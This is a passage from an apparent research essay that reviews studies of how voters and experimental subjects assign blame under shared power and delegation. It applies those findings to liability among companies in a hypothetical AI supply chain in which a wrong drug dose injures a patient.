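If the true penalty is 1 point of the vote, the researcher will measure a penalty of 0.5 when governments account for half of the variation in unemployment and 0.2 when they account for only a fifth, even though voters are equally strict in both cases about what their government did.

Coalitions are only one reason why a government might have little control. Hibbs also mentions small economies that depend on foreign trade, and countries that have given up their own monetary policy by joining the euro. Belgium, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are all small trading economies, and all are in the low-clarity group. So some of the apparent effect of shared power may be an effect of foreign trade. (The overlap is far from complete, since Austria, Ireland and New Zealand are small trading economies with high clarity.)

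In *The Economic Vote: How Political and Economic Institutions Condition Election Results*, Duch and Stevenson (2008) theorise that voters want to choose competent managers and use the state of the economy as evidence of competence. On this theory, the economy is poor evidence about a party that shared control with three others, so sensible voters give it less weight. Duch and Stevenson analysed 165 election surveys from 19 countries over 20 years and found that economic voting exists and that its strength varies significantly with the political setting.

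On this theory, voters are not making a mistake when they punish a coalition less. But its parties still have less to fear from a bad economy, just as a company that owes half of a loss has less reason to prevent it.

### The retests

Royed, Leyden and Borrelli (2000), in *Is 'Clarity of Responsibility' Important for Economic Voting?*, tested how robust Powell and Whitten's finding was. They nearly repeated the original analysis, then varied it by adding more recent elections and using different economic indicators, vote measures and statistical models. In 2003 the same journal published a reply entitled *Questionable analyses with no theoretical innovation*. Such disputes are hard to settle because researchers can defend several ways of measuring almost everything in the hypothesis.

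Later researchers questioned the choice to treat clarity as a more or less permanent feature of a country. Sweden, for example, is in the high-clarity group. But Maeda notes that before the 1979 election, Sweden's government consisted of a single party that had won 11.1% of the vote and held 39 of the 349 seats in parliament. That party needed other parties' help to pass anything, so responsibility was probably much less clear than the classification suggests.

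Nadeau, Niemi and Yoshinaka (2002) built an index of clarity of responsibility that could change from year to year, combining long-term institutions with medium-term and short-term conditions. They tested it on surveys of individual voters in eight European countries over 16 years and found a strong relationship between clarity and economic voting. Clarity also varied substantially over time within countries. The index therefore provides better evidence than a comparison of two fixed groups, because researchers can compare a country with itself under a different government. But the sample is small and entirely European.

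Hobolt, Tilley and Banducci (2013), in *Clarity of responsibility*, separated how far a country's formal rules disperse power, whether between national institutions or between levels of government, from how cohesive the current government is. Earlier indices had combined the two. Using surveys from 27 European countries, they found that voters' ability to hold governments to account depended mainly on whether there was a cohesive government that voters could identify. Formal rules had no direct effect. Both results applied to the management of public services as well as to the economy.

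Hobolt and colleagues' result concerns only the direct effect of formal rules, which could still weaken accountability indirectly by changing what sort of government a country gets. Proportional electoral systems, for example, tend to bring more parties into parliament, which makes coalitions more likely. The result does count against the idea that a federal constitution or a second chamber confuses voters by itself, even when a united party is in charge.

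However, *A research note on accountability and institutional clarity* (2022) reaches a different conclusion about formal power. It looks separately at how countries divide power within one level of government and how they divide it between levels, such as a national government and its regions. Both kinds of division affected how much support for the governing parties depended on their performance, and the effects differed between policy areas. This difference is plausible because where regions run schools and the national government sets taxes, voters might know whom to blame for one problem but not for another. It could also explain part of the disagreement with Hobolt and colleagues, since an analysis that averages over policy areas may miss an effect confined to some of them.

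The most sceptical retest is Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck's *Rules, Institutions and the Economic Vote* (2017). They criticised earlier work because almost all of it split the data into small samples, and because different researchers measured clarity of responsibility with different indicators. They assembled a large pool of elections and tested the indicators separately, then combined them into two indices, one for institutional rules and one for patterns of power. They found some signs that economic voting was stronger where clarity was high, but neither index significantly changed the overall effect of economic growth on the vote.

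The hypothesis has also held up poorly outside the countries that inspired it. *Economic Voting in Latin America* (2018) examines presidential elections in 18 countries and concludes that the usual European idea of clarity is a poor guide to economic voting there, although different institutions did have a powerful effect. One likely reason is that voters can easily identify a directly elected president, however many parties sit in the legislature, so the number of parties in a coalition is a weaker measure of clarity than it is in Belgium.

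Specialists have judged this evidence differently. Hibbs finds the evidence for the hypothesis persuasive but complains that much of the research consists of ad hoc statistical tests with little theory behind them. Duch and Stevenson, quoted by Maeda, call the evidence from national election results "fragile". Both judgements could be right if the results depend on the type of data. Surveys of individual voters have supported the hypothesis fairly well, at least in Europe and when researchers measured who was actually in government. National vote totals have supported it much less consistently.

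### Satisfaction with democracy

Voters who can't tell which party to punish might become dissatisfied with the whole system instead, or they might not react. Several researchers have therefore studied satisfaction with democracy, using surveys that ask people how satisfied they are with the way democracy works in their country. Kestilä-Kekkonen and Söderlund (2017), in *Is It All About the Economy?*, found that broad coalitions in Europe reduced the damage that economic downturns did to this satisfaction. So the dissatisfaction did not simply move from the governing parties to the system.

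A more recent analysis covers 30 democracies from 1990 onwards, with 619 observations, each the average satisfaction in one country in one year. Its main measure of clarity adapts Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck's index of power. A country gets one point for each of five conditions: a single governing party, a majority in parliament, few parties overall, an economy relatively closed to trade, and a government that has been in office for a long time.

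In the statistical model, each percentage point of economic growth changes satisfaction by −0.017 + 0.012 × the clarity score, so 3% growth has three times that effect. Dividing an effect by 1.11, the standard deviation of the satisfaction scale, shows how large it is relative to the normal variation in satisfaction.

| Clarity score | Effect of one point of growth | Effect of 3% growth | In standard deviations |
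|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (highest) | −0.017 + 0.060 = 0.043 | 0.129 | 0.12 |
| 3 (moderate) | −0.017 + 0.036 = 0.019 | 0.057 | 0.05 |
| 0 (lowest) | −0.017 | −0.051 | −0.05 |

At scores below about 2.5, the effect of growth is too small to distinguish from zero, so the negative number in the last row does not mean that growth makes people unhappy with democracy.

These effects are small. In a country where responsibility is as clear as possible, a year of healthy growth is associated with a rise in satisfaction of about an eighth of a standard deviation. Moving from moderate clarity to the highest level adds only 0.072 to that rise, or about a fifteenth of a standard deviation. Few people would notice this difference on a scale with observed values from −2.33 to 2.92. However, the standard deviation includes lasting differences between countries, so the effects would look somewhat larger compared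 with changes within a single country.

The analysis also used two other measures of clarity. One is based on formal institutions: the electoral system, whether the country is federal, whether it has a president, and how long it has been a democracy. The other, called power-sharing, combines the number of governing parties with their share of seats in parliament. For each measure, the analysis tested whether greater clarity strengthened the effect of growth or unemployment.

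| Measure of clarity | Strengthens the effect of growth? | Strengthens the effect of unemployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Power index | Yes | Yes |
| Formal institutions | Only marginally significant | No |
| Power-sharing | No | Yes |

All three measures point in the expected direction, but only one gives a clear result for both growth and unemployment. A researcher who had tested only formal institutions and unemployment would have concluded that clarity made no difference. The weak result for formal institutions is consistent with Hobolt and colleagues' finding that the make-up of the government matters more.

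The power index mixes two explanations. One of its five conditions is openness to trade, which reduces how much a government can do but does not make it harder to see who governs. That fits Kramer's explanation, not Powell and Whitten's. The index can therefore show that satisfaction follows the economy more closely in some settings than in others, but not whether voters there are better informed or their governments more powerful.

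### Whether voters have an alternative

Voters who want to punish a government also need someone else to vote for. Maeda argues that researchers had neglected this. If there is one large opposition party, everyone who is angry with the government can vote for that party. If the alternatives are a communist party, a farmers' party and a green party, many angry voters will not want any of them in power and may keep voting for the government.

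Maeda measures how divided the opposition is by the effective number of opposition parties, which weights parties by size. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the parties' shares of opposition seats. Two equal parties give 1 / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 2. Two parties with 90% and 10% of the seats give only about 1.2, because the small party adds little to the count. Across Maeda's 145 elections, the number ranged from 1 to 6.7 and averaged 2.1.

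For example, Japan's two largest opposition parties merged in 2003, which cut the effective number from 2.48 to 1.82. At the election that November, the merged party went from 137 seats to 177. The ruling Liberal Democrats lost ten seats, but small opposition parties also lost seats, with the Communists falling from 20 to 9 and the Social Democrats from 18 to 6. Much of the merged party's gain may therefore have come from voters who already opposed the government.

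In the high-clarity countries, Maeda found that unemployment reduced governments' vote share by a statistically significant amount only when the opposition was fairly united, with an effective number of opposition parties below about 2.5. In the low-clarity countries, unemployment had no significant effect, however united the opposition was. Maeda concludes that voters punish governments for the economy only if responsibility is clear and the opposition is united.

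The numbers for the high-clarity countries are weaker support than they seem for the claim that a fragmented opposition protects governments. In these countries, the estimated vote loss from one point of unemployment is 0.339 + 0.082 × the effective number of opposition parties, or 0.42 points of the vote with one opposition party, 0.50 with two and 0.67 with four. The estimated punishment gets slightly larger as the opposition fragments, but it stops being statistically significant because it also becomes much less precise. Fragmentation may still protect governments, but these figures don't show that it does.

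Maeda's second analysis, which combines all the countries and lets the effect of unemployment depend on both clarity and the opposition, gives a more favourable result. Before Ireland's 1987 election, unemployment was 16.8%, clarity was high and the effective number of opposition parties was 1.39. The model implies that each point of unemployment reduced the government's vote share by 0.56 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.87). Multiplying by 16.8 gives a loss of 9.4 points, compared with an actual loss of 15.1. The 9.4 figure overstates the loss that better economic policy could have prevented, because it is measured against having no unemployment at all. In the model, the effect would not have been significant if the effective number of opposition parties had been above 3.2, or if Ireland had been a low-clarity country.

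Nascimento da Silva's *Clarity of Alternatives* uses 100 election surveys from 41 democracies between 1996 and 2021. It finds that economic voting was stronger when the alternatives were clearer, meaning that voters saw a larger difference between the policy positions of the governing parties and those of their challengers.

Clear alternatives partly substituted for clear responsibility, since differences between the parties mattered most where responsibility was hardest to assign. The theory behind this work had predicted that the two would reinforce each other. The result is also hard to reconcile with Maeda's conclusion that voters need both, but the two studies measure different things. Maeda counts opposition parties, and expects distinctive ones to put off moderate voters. Nascimento da Silva measures how far apart voters think the government and its rivals are, and finds that distance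 helps. A country could have one opposition party that sounds just like the government, or five that all sound quite different from it.

If Nascimento da Silva's result holds up, shared power weakens accountability less than Powell and Whitten's original contrast implied. Voters who can't tell which governing party caused a problem can still vote them all out, provided an opponent clearly offers a different policy.

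### Few countries, slow change and many indices

If clarity is a fixed feature of each country, Maeda's 145 elections amount to a comparison of ten countries with seven. Another Belgian election adds information about Belgian voters, but it doesn't add another country with Belgium's institutions. Maeda checked that the results held when any one country was removed. That guards against one unusual country driving the results, but not against some other difference between the two groups.

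The high-clarity and low-clarity countries differ in several other ways. The high-clarity group includes all five English-speaking countries in the sample, most of which had two dominant parties for much of the period. The low-clarity group includes countries such as Belgium and Norway, which often had four or five sizeable opposition parties. Countries where responsibility is hard to assign therefore tend to lack an obvious alternative government, and many of them depend heavily on trade. Maeda points out that earlier researchers who counted all the parties in parliament had this problem, because a high count could mean many parties in government or many in opposition. Statistical controls can help separate these influences, but not reliably with so few countries.

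Measures that follow changes in government over time, such as Nadeau and colleagues' index, reduce the problem but don't remove it, because governments don't change at random. Parties may form a broad coalition because the economy is in crisis, and voters may then forgive the bad economy because they think the crisis came from abroad. In that case the crisis led to both the coalition and the leniency, and sharing power didn't make voters more lenient.

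Another difficulty is the number of possible indices. Powell and Whitten's five features can make 31 different indices, depending on which ones a researcher includes. Testing each index with unemployment, growth and inflation would take 93 analyses, before any choice of years or countries. Even if clarity made no difference, about one analysis in twenty would be expected to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. An honest researcher could therefore mistake a chance result for a real effect by stopping at the first sensible index that reaches it.

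A coalition's combined vote also doesn't show voters moving between its parties. Suppose a two-party coalition presides over a recession, and a tenth of the voters switch from the larger party to the smaller one. The combined vote doesn't change, so an analysis of the coalition's national total would record no punishment, even though voters punished the larger party.

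## Elections: whom voters blame, how officials respond, and what carries over to AI

If voters punish shared governments less, politicians in those governments might also behave worse. Studies of economic voting can't test this well, because a government can work hard and still preside over a recession. Corruption is a better test, because officials choose whether to take bribes and their superiors choose how hard to look for bribery.

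### Whether unclear responsibility leads to corruption

Tavits (2007), in *Clarity of responsibility and corruption*, argued that politicians have more reason to keep corruption down when voters can tell whom to punish for it. The analysis covered 39 countries and used corruption ratings from Transparency International and the World Bank, according to Bäck, Teorell and Lindberg (2016), in *Cabinets, Prime Ministers and Corruption*. Tavits treated responsibility as clearer when one party governed with a majority, governments lasted longer, the opposition had little influence over policy, and parliament contained few parties. Countries with majority governments, longer-lasting governments and fewer parties had less corruption.

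Corruption may shorten the life of governments as well as thrive under short-lived ones, because a bribery scandal can bring a government down.

Schwindt-Bayer and Tavits (2016) later tested the argument in *Clarity of Responsibility, Accountability, and Corruption*. They first compared 76 countries between 1990 and 2010 and found less perceived corruption where responsibility was clearer. They then studied voters, using national surveys from more than 20 countries and a survey experiment in the United States. People were less likely to vote for the governing party when corruption and clarity were both high (Rice University, *Rice political scientist examines political corruption in new book*). Finally, they looked for signs that politicians respond to this threat and found them more likely to fight corruption where clarity was high.

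The experiment lets researchers vary clarity themselves, which rules out many of the other differences between countries as explanations. But it tests only how voters react. The publisher's summary of the book describes the tests on politicians as preliminary, so the evidence is weakest on whether officials behave better when they expect voters to hold them responsible.

In *Corruption performance voting and the electoral context*, Ecker, Glinitzer and Meyer (2016) analysed survey responses from 19,782 voters in 20 European elections, who rated how widespread corruption was among politicians on a four-point scale. For a typical voter with no party loyalty, each step up the scale lowered the probability of voting for a governing party by about 5.4 percentage points, similar to the usual effect of a one-step change in people's view of the economy. But even among voters, Ecker and colleagues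 found no evidence that this effect depended, as expected, on clarity of responsibility, which they measured mainly by how united the government was.

That result is too imprecise to rule out an effect of clarity. Their clarity index runs from 0 to 1. For the typical voter, their estimates imply that each step of perceived corruption has an effect of

−0.155 − 0.120 × clarity

on the log-odds of voting for the government, the scale on which such models work. The effect is therefore −0.155 at the lowest clarity and −0.275 at the highest, which is about three quarters larger. However, the 95% confidence interval for the −0.120 runs from roughly −0.35 to +0.11. Going from the lowest clarity to the highest might more than triple the punishment, or might reduce it by about two thirds. Thousands of voters don't help much here, because clarity differs only between elections and there were just 20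 of those.

### Why the corruption studies disagree

Ecker and colleagues suggest that clarity of responsibility matters less for corruption than for the economy. Economic policy usually needs new laws, so a government without a majority can blame the opposition for blocking them. Fighting corruption mostly means enforcing existing laws, which is the government's own job. Scandals also tend to involve named individuals, so a voter who reads that a particular minister took a bribe can blame that minister without knowing how a coalition divides its work.

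This is plausible, but the survey asked about politicians in general, so it doesn't show that voters had particular culprits in mind. *Corruption Voting and Political Context* (Xezonakis, 2012) used the same round of the same international survey and found that features of the party system related to clarity of responsibility did affect how much corruption influenced votes. If corruption scandals always made responsibility obvious, those features should not have mattered. The choice of measure probably explains part of the disagreement, as it does in research on the economy.

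The studies also measure different outcomes. Tavits compared levels of corruption across countries, while Ecker and colleagues looked at how people voted. Both results could be correct if clear responsibility reduces corruption in some way other than through elections.

Bäck and colleagues propose such a route. Voters seldom know what happens inside a ministry, but a prime minister may find out and can dismiss the minister. The researchers therefore expect corruption to depend less on whether voters can assign blame than on whether the prime minister has power over the cabinet. They tested the role of voters' ability to assign blame in 27 European democracies and the role of the prime minister's power in 26, with data going back to 1945 for some countries. Corruption was no lower under majority, single-party or long-lasting governments.

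Corruption was lower where prime ministers had more formal power. Bäck and colleagues counted how many of seven powers each prime minister had, including the rights to appoint ministers, dismiss them and control the cabinet's agenda. In their fullest model, each additional power was associated with a drop of 0.079 in the corruption index. Going from one power to all seven corresponds to a drop of 0.48, or about 63% of a standard deviation.

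This comparison also has problems. Corruption hardly changed within most of these countries, and prime ministers' powers changed in only two, so the result rests on differences between countries. Bäck and colleagues adjusted for each country's history of corruption, which helps. They also had to assume that prime ministers want less corruption than their ministers do, which they acknowledge may not always be true.

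Together, these studies somewhat support the idea that unclear responsibility leads officials to behave worse, but the link is not well established. It appears in broad international comparisons and is absent from at least one long-running European comparison.

### Blame that settles on the leading parties

Voters might concentrate blame on one or two parties in a coalition, so smaller losses for each party don't necessarily mean that blame has disappeared. Duch and Falcó-Gimeno (2021), in *Collective Decision Making and the Economic Vote*, looked for this concentration in 175 voter surveys from 28 democracies between 1988 and 2010. They estimated how many percentage points of support each party would lose if voters' view of the economy worsened by one step.

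A party governing alone lost 5 to 6 points more than an opposition party. The average coalition party lost only 1.2 to 1.4 points more, but losses varied widely with the offices a party held. The prime minister's party lost about 2.4 points more than its partners, and the finance minister's party about 1.1 more. A party that held both offices lost about as much as a party governing alone, and a party that held neither lost almost nothing.

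Comparing individual parties also exaggerates how much sharing power reduces the total punishment from voters. Just over a third of the coalition parties in the data held the office of prime minister, which implies an average of about 2.8 parties per coalition. Multiplying the average party's loss by 2.8 suggests, as a rough estimate, that a coalition as a whole loses between half and three quarters as much as a party governing alone.

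Duch and Falcó-Gimeno expected the finance minister's party to take more blame when coalition partners each control policy in their own ministries. They could not observe cabinet meetings, so they compared the parties' election manifestos. If one party wrote mostly about farming and another mostly about the economy, they assumed each would control its own area. The table gives the extra loss from holding each office.

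| Office held by the party | Partners emphasise similar policies | Partners emphasise different policies |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | 2.2 points | 1.9 points |
| Finance minister | 0.0 points | 2.7 points |

So voters seem to blame the prime minister's party in both kinds of coalition, but blame the finance minister's party only when it appears to be in charge of the economy. This is a sensible way to judge a coalition, and many voters know enough to do it. In most of the 19 countries where a survey asked, at least half the respondents could pick out the finance minister's name from a list of four. (Canada, the United States, South Korea and Poland were the exceptions.)

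Laboratory experiments had suggested that people blame whoever proposes a joint decision. Duch and Falcó-Gimeno tested a version of this idea with 177 people in Ireland and the Netherlands, who read about an invented three-party government and then rated each party. Some read that the parties had drafted economic policy together, and others that the finance minister had drafted it alone. The person announcing the policy also varied between the prime minister and the finance minister.

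When the economy did badly and the finance minister made the announcement, people rated that minister's party about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale if the minister had drafted the policy alone. Who drafted the policy made almost no difference to the party's rating when the prime minister made the announcement, and little difference when the economy did well. The experiment was small, but it suggests that people respond to who speaks for a decision as well as to who made it.

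### What voters learn when partners argue

When coalition partners agree in public, voters have few clues about which party wanted what. Plescia and Kritzinger (2021), in *When Marriage Gets Hard*, examined whether open conflict makes responsibility clearer. They used a database of news reports to score how often governing parties criticised or cooperated with each other, and combined the scores with surveys from 25 European countries in 2004, 2009 and 2014. They estimated how likely people were to vote for a governing party, depending on whether they thought the economy was improving or getting worse.

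| Party and level of conflict | Economy seen as better | Economy seen as worse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any governing party, low conflict | 38% | 31% | 7 points |
| Any governing party, high conflict | 58% | 26% | 32 points |
| Prime minister's party, low conflict | 28% | 20% | 8 points |
| Prime minister's party, high conflict | 33% | 15% | 18 points |
| Largest junior partner, low conflict | 15% | 15% | 0 points |
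| Largest junior partner, high conflict | 10% | 3% | 7 points |

The economy mattered more to voters when the coalition partners argued. When conflict was low, it made no difference to the junior partner's support. Arguing in public may show voters what a junior partner stands for, but it also makes it harder for that party to avoid blame for a recession.

Plescia and Kritzinger emphasise punishment, but their figures show at least as much reward. High conflict raised combined support for the governing parties by 20 points among people who were happy with the economy and lowered it by only 5 among those who were unhappy. Conflict by itself had no clear effect on support, so these separate changes are less certain than the widening gap between the two groups.

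They also expected conflict to direct blame at whichever party ran the economic ministries. The results were in the expected direction, but the difference was statistically significant only for junior partners, and only five of the 49 governments had put a junior partner in full control of the economy. The conflict score covered disputes about any subject and used news sources only in English, Spanish and Portuguese. A recession can also make partners quarrel and voters think harder about the economy, in which case conflict would accompany the stronger reaction without having caused it.

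### Party loyalty

Even well-informed voters can interpret information to suit their own side. Earlier studies found that the government's supporters credit it for a good economy but blame banks or the world economy for a bad one. Tromborg (2022), in *Can responsibility attributions be sensible in the presence of partisan‐motivated reasoning?*, pointed out that nobody can vote against the world economy. For elections to work, voters need to see that the government is more responsible than the opposition, even if they also blame outside forces.

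In 2019, Tromborg asked 1,790 people in Denmark and 1,987 in the United Kingdom how responsible each party was for the recent state of the economy. Party loyalty distorted the answers. British opposition supporters who thought the economy had become much better said their own party was more responsible for this than the government was. Danish government supporters held their party less responsible when they thought the economy had got worse.

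Yet on average, government supporters and people with no party loyalty held the government more responsible than the opposition, whatever they thought of the economy. Even Danish government supporters who thought the economy had become much worse did so. Loyalty seems to affect how much responsibility people assign to each side without changing which side they hold more responsible, at least among people who don't support the opposition.

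Loyal voters may still not act on that judgement. In Ecker and colleagues' data, government supporters who thought corruption hardly ever happened had a 94.3% probability of voting for the government, compared with 91.4% for those who thought it was very widespread. Corruption mattered more to voters without a party, but only if they thought a change of government would achieve something. Each step up in perceived corruption lowered the probability of voting for the government by 7.8 points among those with the strongest faith in change, but made no detectable difference among those with the least.

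### How far the comparison with AI goes

None of these studies covered AI companies, so applying their results to AI supply chains is inference. But in both settings, several parties contribute to a bad outcome, outsiders can't see who decided what, and each contributor benefits from blaming the others. A junior coalition partner might blame the finance minister for a recession, much as C, in the dosing case, would blame B's model for the wrong dose.

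The main differences lie in what the person judging can do.

| | A voter after a recession | A court after a wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Has the news and whatever the parties choose to say | Can order companies to hand over test results, training records and contracts |
| Judgement | Usually has one ballot to cover every issue | Can reach a separate finding on each company for this injury |
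| Sanction | Can support a party or abandon it | Can hold several companies liable at once, in different amounts |
| Compensation | Cannot obtain any | Can order payment to the patient |
| Shifting the cost | Parties can't insure against lost votes | Companies can use insurance and indemnities |

Because of these differences, the finding that coalition parties lose fewer votes is weak evidence about whether companies in long supply chains pay less in damages. A patient can sue A, B, C and D together. If B were the only company in the chain, the patient could collect no more than $50,000, so having other companies to sue may improve the patient's chance of full compensation. But a court's powers help only after somebody sues, and a patient who has heard only of D may have trouble discovering that B exists.

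Electoral research is more relevant to pressure from outside the courts. A clinic choosing a supplier resembles a voter in that it has limited information about who caused past failures, and its main way to punish a supplier is to take its business elsewhere. Newspaper readers who hear about an injury also resemble voters, but they may have no way to punish the companies involved.

Duch and Falcó-Gimeno's results suggest that this kind of pressure will fall on the company that seems to be in charge. In the dosing case that might be D, whose nurse gave the drug, or C, whose name is on the screen. If C advertised that its application ran on A's famous model, some of the blame might shift to A. B might escape public notice even though it removed the refusals, much like a coalition partner without an important ministry. Blame could match fault even less well than it does in politics, because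 few patients could name a fine-tuner, while many voters can name their finance minister. Researchers could test whether people blame the company that seems to be in charge by describing the same injury to different people and varying which company had announced the product.

Plescia and Kritzinger's results suggest that the public would learn more from companies that accuse each other openly than from companies that settle their differences in private. If C sued B for a share of the damages, the public might learn about both the missing check and the missing refusals from their arguments, whereas it would learn about neither if C quietly honoured an indemnity. Companies have an interest in slanting their accusations, but political parties have the same interest.

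Ecker and colleagues' finding about faith in change suggests another hypothesis. Clinics that think all medical AI products have the same faults may stay with a supplier after an accident, even if they know who caused it. Clear responsibility would then put little commercial pressure on companies unless customers could also find a safer product.

Other findings from elections don't apply well to AI. The sizes of the electoral effects can't be converted into damages or lost sales, and an index based on coalitions and parliamentary majorities can't measure how clear responsibility is in a supply chain. Party loyalty is also a doubtful guide. Some customers may like a particular AI company, but few will have the loyalty that keeps more than 90% of a government's supporters voting for it despite widespread corruption.

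The corruption studies are a weak basis for predicting that companies will be careless when responsibility is unclear. Taking a bribe is usually deliberate, whereas B never noticed the danger it was creating. The studies' findings also conflict on whether clear responsibility reduces corruption. Holmström's theorem gives a stronger reason to expect too little care from companies that share a loss, because it depends on what each company pays rather than on how voters behave.

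Bäck and colleagues' alternative may be more useful, since it concerns supervision by an insider who can see more than the public. A company that supplies a model could play a similar role if its contracts let it inspect what customers do with the model and cut them off. But a prime minister has a reason to supervise ministers, because a minister's bribes can lead to the prime minister losing office. The supplier would have much less reason to supervise its customers if it expected neither to be blamed nor to have to pay for what they did.

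## Experiments on delegation: does handing off a task reduce blame?

A supplier that expects no blame for what its customers do has a motive to leave unpleasant decisions to them. Economists have tested this motive in laboratory games in which one player can let another do something unfair. Other players can then punish either of them by cutting their real-money earnings. Most of these games are versions of the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the others have no say.

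### A game with a delegate

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four, each with a decider, a delegate and two recipients. Each group had 20 points to divide, each worth 3 Swiss francs (about $2.40 at the time).

1. The decider chooses between a fair split, which gives all four players 5 points, and an unfair one, which gives the decider and the delegate 9 points each and the recipients 1 each. Alternatively, the decider can pass the choice to the delegate.
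2. A delegate who receives the choice must pick one of the same two splits.
3. One recipient, drawn at random, may pay 1 point to take away up to 7 points in total from the other players, in any combination.

Recipients said in advance how they would punish in each possible situation. The table shows the average number of points they took away.

| Who chose, and what | Taken from the decider | Taken from the delegate |
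|---|---|---|
| Decider, fair split | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Decider, unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Delegate, fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Delegate, unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |

Deciders who delegated avoided about 70% of the punishment for an unfair split, and most of it fell on the delegate instead. Delegating was also the most profitable choice. A decider who chose the unfair split kept 9 − 4.27 = 4.73 points on average, and one who chose the fair split kept about 4.8. Delegates chose the unfair split 40% of the time, so a decider who delegated could expect

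0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93 points.

Many deciders seem to have expected this. When recipients could punish, 56% of deciders delegated, compared with 17% in a version without punishment. In another version, students played ten rounds in changing groups. Recipients kept punishing mainly the delegate, and the share of deciders who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

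The recipients had some reason to blame the delegate, who could have chosen the fair split. Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people hold each player responsible according to how much that player's choice raised the probability of the unfair outcome. If the recipients knew how often people made each choice, they would have put the probability of an unfair split at about 39% before anyone moved. Delegating raised it to 40%, and the delegate's unfair choice raised it to 100%. The decider would then bear responsibility for 1 of the 61 percentage points, or about 2% of the total.

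Recipients were harsher than that and gave the decider a quarter of the punishment, perhaps because the decider could have guaranteed a fair split. Still, the proposed measure explained punishment across versions of the game better than theories based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions. By the same measure, B would bear much of the responsibility in the dosing case, because a wrong dose was very unlikely while the model refused to give any dose.

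### Intermediaries with little or no choice

A company in the middle of an AI supply chain may have much less freedom than Bartling and Fischbacher's delegates. For instance, it may be unable to fix a fault in a model it bought. Several experiments therefore restrict what the intermediary can do.

In one of Bartling and Fischbacher's variants, the decider could pass the choice only to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. Oexl and Grossman (2013) kept a human intermediary but let that person choose only between two unfair splits. The decider could split $20 equally among four people, choose one of the unfair splits, or pass the choice to the intermediary. Both unfair splits gave $9 each to the decider and the intermediary, and they differed only in which of the two recipients got the remaining $2. In a second version, the intermediary just pressed a button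 that made a computer pick one of the unfair splits at random.

In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, Coffman (2011) let a first player either divide $10 with a poorer player or sell an intermediary the right to divide it. Selling the right for $10 left the poorer player with nothing, as if the first player had kept all $10. A fourth player, who had lost no money, could then reduce the first player's earnings but not the intermediary's.

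The next table compares the punishment for an unfair outcome when the first player acted directly and when the first player used an intermediary.

| What the intermediary could do | First player: direct → indirect | Change | Second player: direct → indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose freely (Bartling and Fischbacher) | 4.27 → 1.31 points | −69% | 0.75 → 3.96 points |
| Nothing; a die chose (Bartling and Fischbacher) | 4.64 → 2.98 points | −36% | 0.35 → 0.68 points |
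| Choose between two unfair splits (Oexl and Grossman) | $2.58 → $1.92 | −26% | $0.95 → $1.72 |
| Press a button (Oexl and Grossman) | $2.17 → $1.64 | −24% | $1.06 → $1.20 |
| Buy the right to divide $10, for $10 (Coffman) | $5.22 → $4.30 | −18% | Could not be punished |

Using an intermediary reduced the first player's punishment in every row, and by far the most when the intermediary had a real choice. The rules and currencies differ between laboratories, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The effect isn't universal. In Coffman's experiment, selling didn't reduce punishment for first players who took only $7, and a variant in which the money had to be taken from someone showed no significant reduction.

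In Oexl and Grossman's experiment, intermediaries lost more money when they chose between two unfair splits, even though they could not choose a fair one. This result fits poorly with Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, because the intermediary's choice did not make an unfair outcome any more likely. When the intermediary only pressed a button, the increase was too small to distinguish from zero. A little discretion was apparently enough to attract blame, so a company that makes minor choices about a product may be blamed even if it inherited the product's main faults.

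The two players' combined losses show whether blame moved or disappeared. In Bartling and Fischbacher's main game, the decider and the delegate together lost 5.0 points when the decider was unfair and 5.3 when the delegate was, so the blame moved from one to the other. A die, like an AI model, can't be fined. When the die made the choice, the players' combined loss fell from 5.0 points to 3.7, so about a quarter of the punishment disappeared.

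However, the game's rules caused some of this shifting. A recipient who paid to punish could deduct only 7 points in total, so each point taken from the delegate left one fewer to take from the decider. A recipient who thought both players deserved to lose 7 points could not take 7 from each.

### Proposing, announcing and auctioning

Companies also make decisions jointly. In *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers*, Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson (2014) had groups whose members held unequal numbers of votes decide on a split, then let recipients punish each member separately. Recipients mainly punished the member who had made the proposal and the member with the most votes. There was only weak evidence that they matched each member's punishment to that member's share of the vote. So sharing a decision protected some members much more than others, as it did in coalitions,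 where the prime minister's party took most of the blame for a bad economy.

Letting someone else announce a decision can backfire. In an experiment in Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting Blame?*, either the decider or a spokesperson told recipients how the money had been split. Recipients punished unfair decisions more when a spokesperson delivered them, and they punished both the decider and the spokesperson. They may have seen the arrangement as an attempt to dodge blame, since the spokesperson had no power over the split.

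Handing the decision to a market reduced blame more. In *Competitive Pricing Reduces Wasteful Counterproductive Behaviors*, Bartling, Grieder and Zehnder (2017) studied a powerful buyer who could trade with one of two sellers. Sellers punished the buyer significantly less for a low price if an auction had produced it than if the buyer had dictated it. An AI company that cuts its safety testing might similarly attract less blame if it can attribute the cut to competitive pressure.

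### Public services and contractors

Politicians often delegate work to officials or private firms, and researchers have used survey experiments to test whether this protects them from blame when the work goes badly. The surveys describe an invented or typical situation and ask people whom they blame, so no real money is at stake.

James, Jilke and colleagues (2016), in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, asked 1,000 people about badly maintained streets in England. Each read that local politicians, a unit inside the council, or a private firm under contract managed the work, or read nothing about who managed it. People blamed the politicians less when a council unit managed the work than when the politicians did. Contracting the work to a private firm did not reduce blame, compared with either politicians managing it or no information.

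One possible reason is that people regard choosing a contractor as itself a political decision. If so, D might not escape much blame by pointing out that it bought its application from C. But the evidence on contracting out is mixed. In *Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes*, Albrecht, Korac and colleagues (2025) cite later experiments in which contracting out did shift blame, and one in which people blamed city departments and contractors more often than "the city" itself.

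In their own experiment, Albrecht and colleagues asked 2,277 people in Germany about an invented town where satisfaction with street cleanliness had either risen from 80% to 95% or fallen from 95% to 80%. Participants rated the mayor and the unit that cleaned the streets on scales from 1 to 7.

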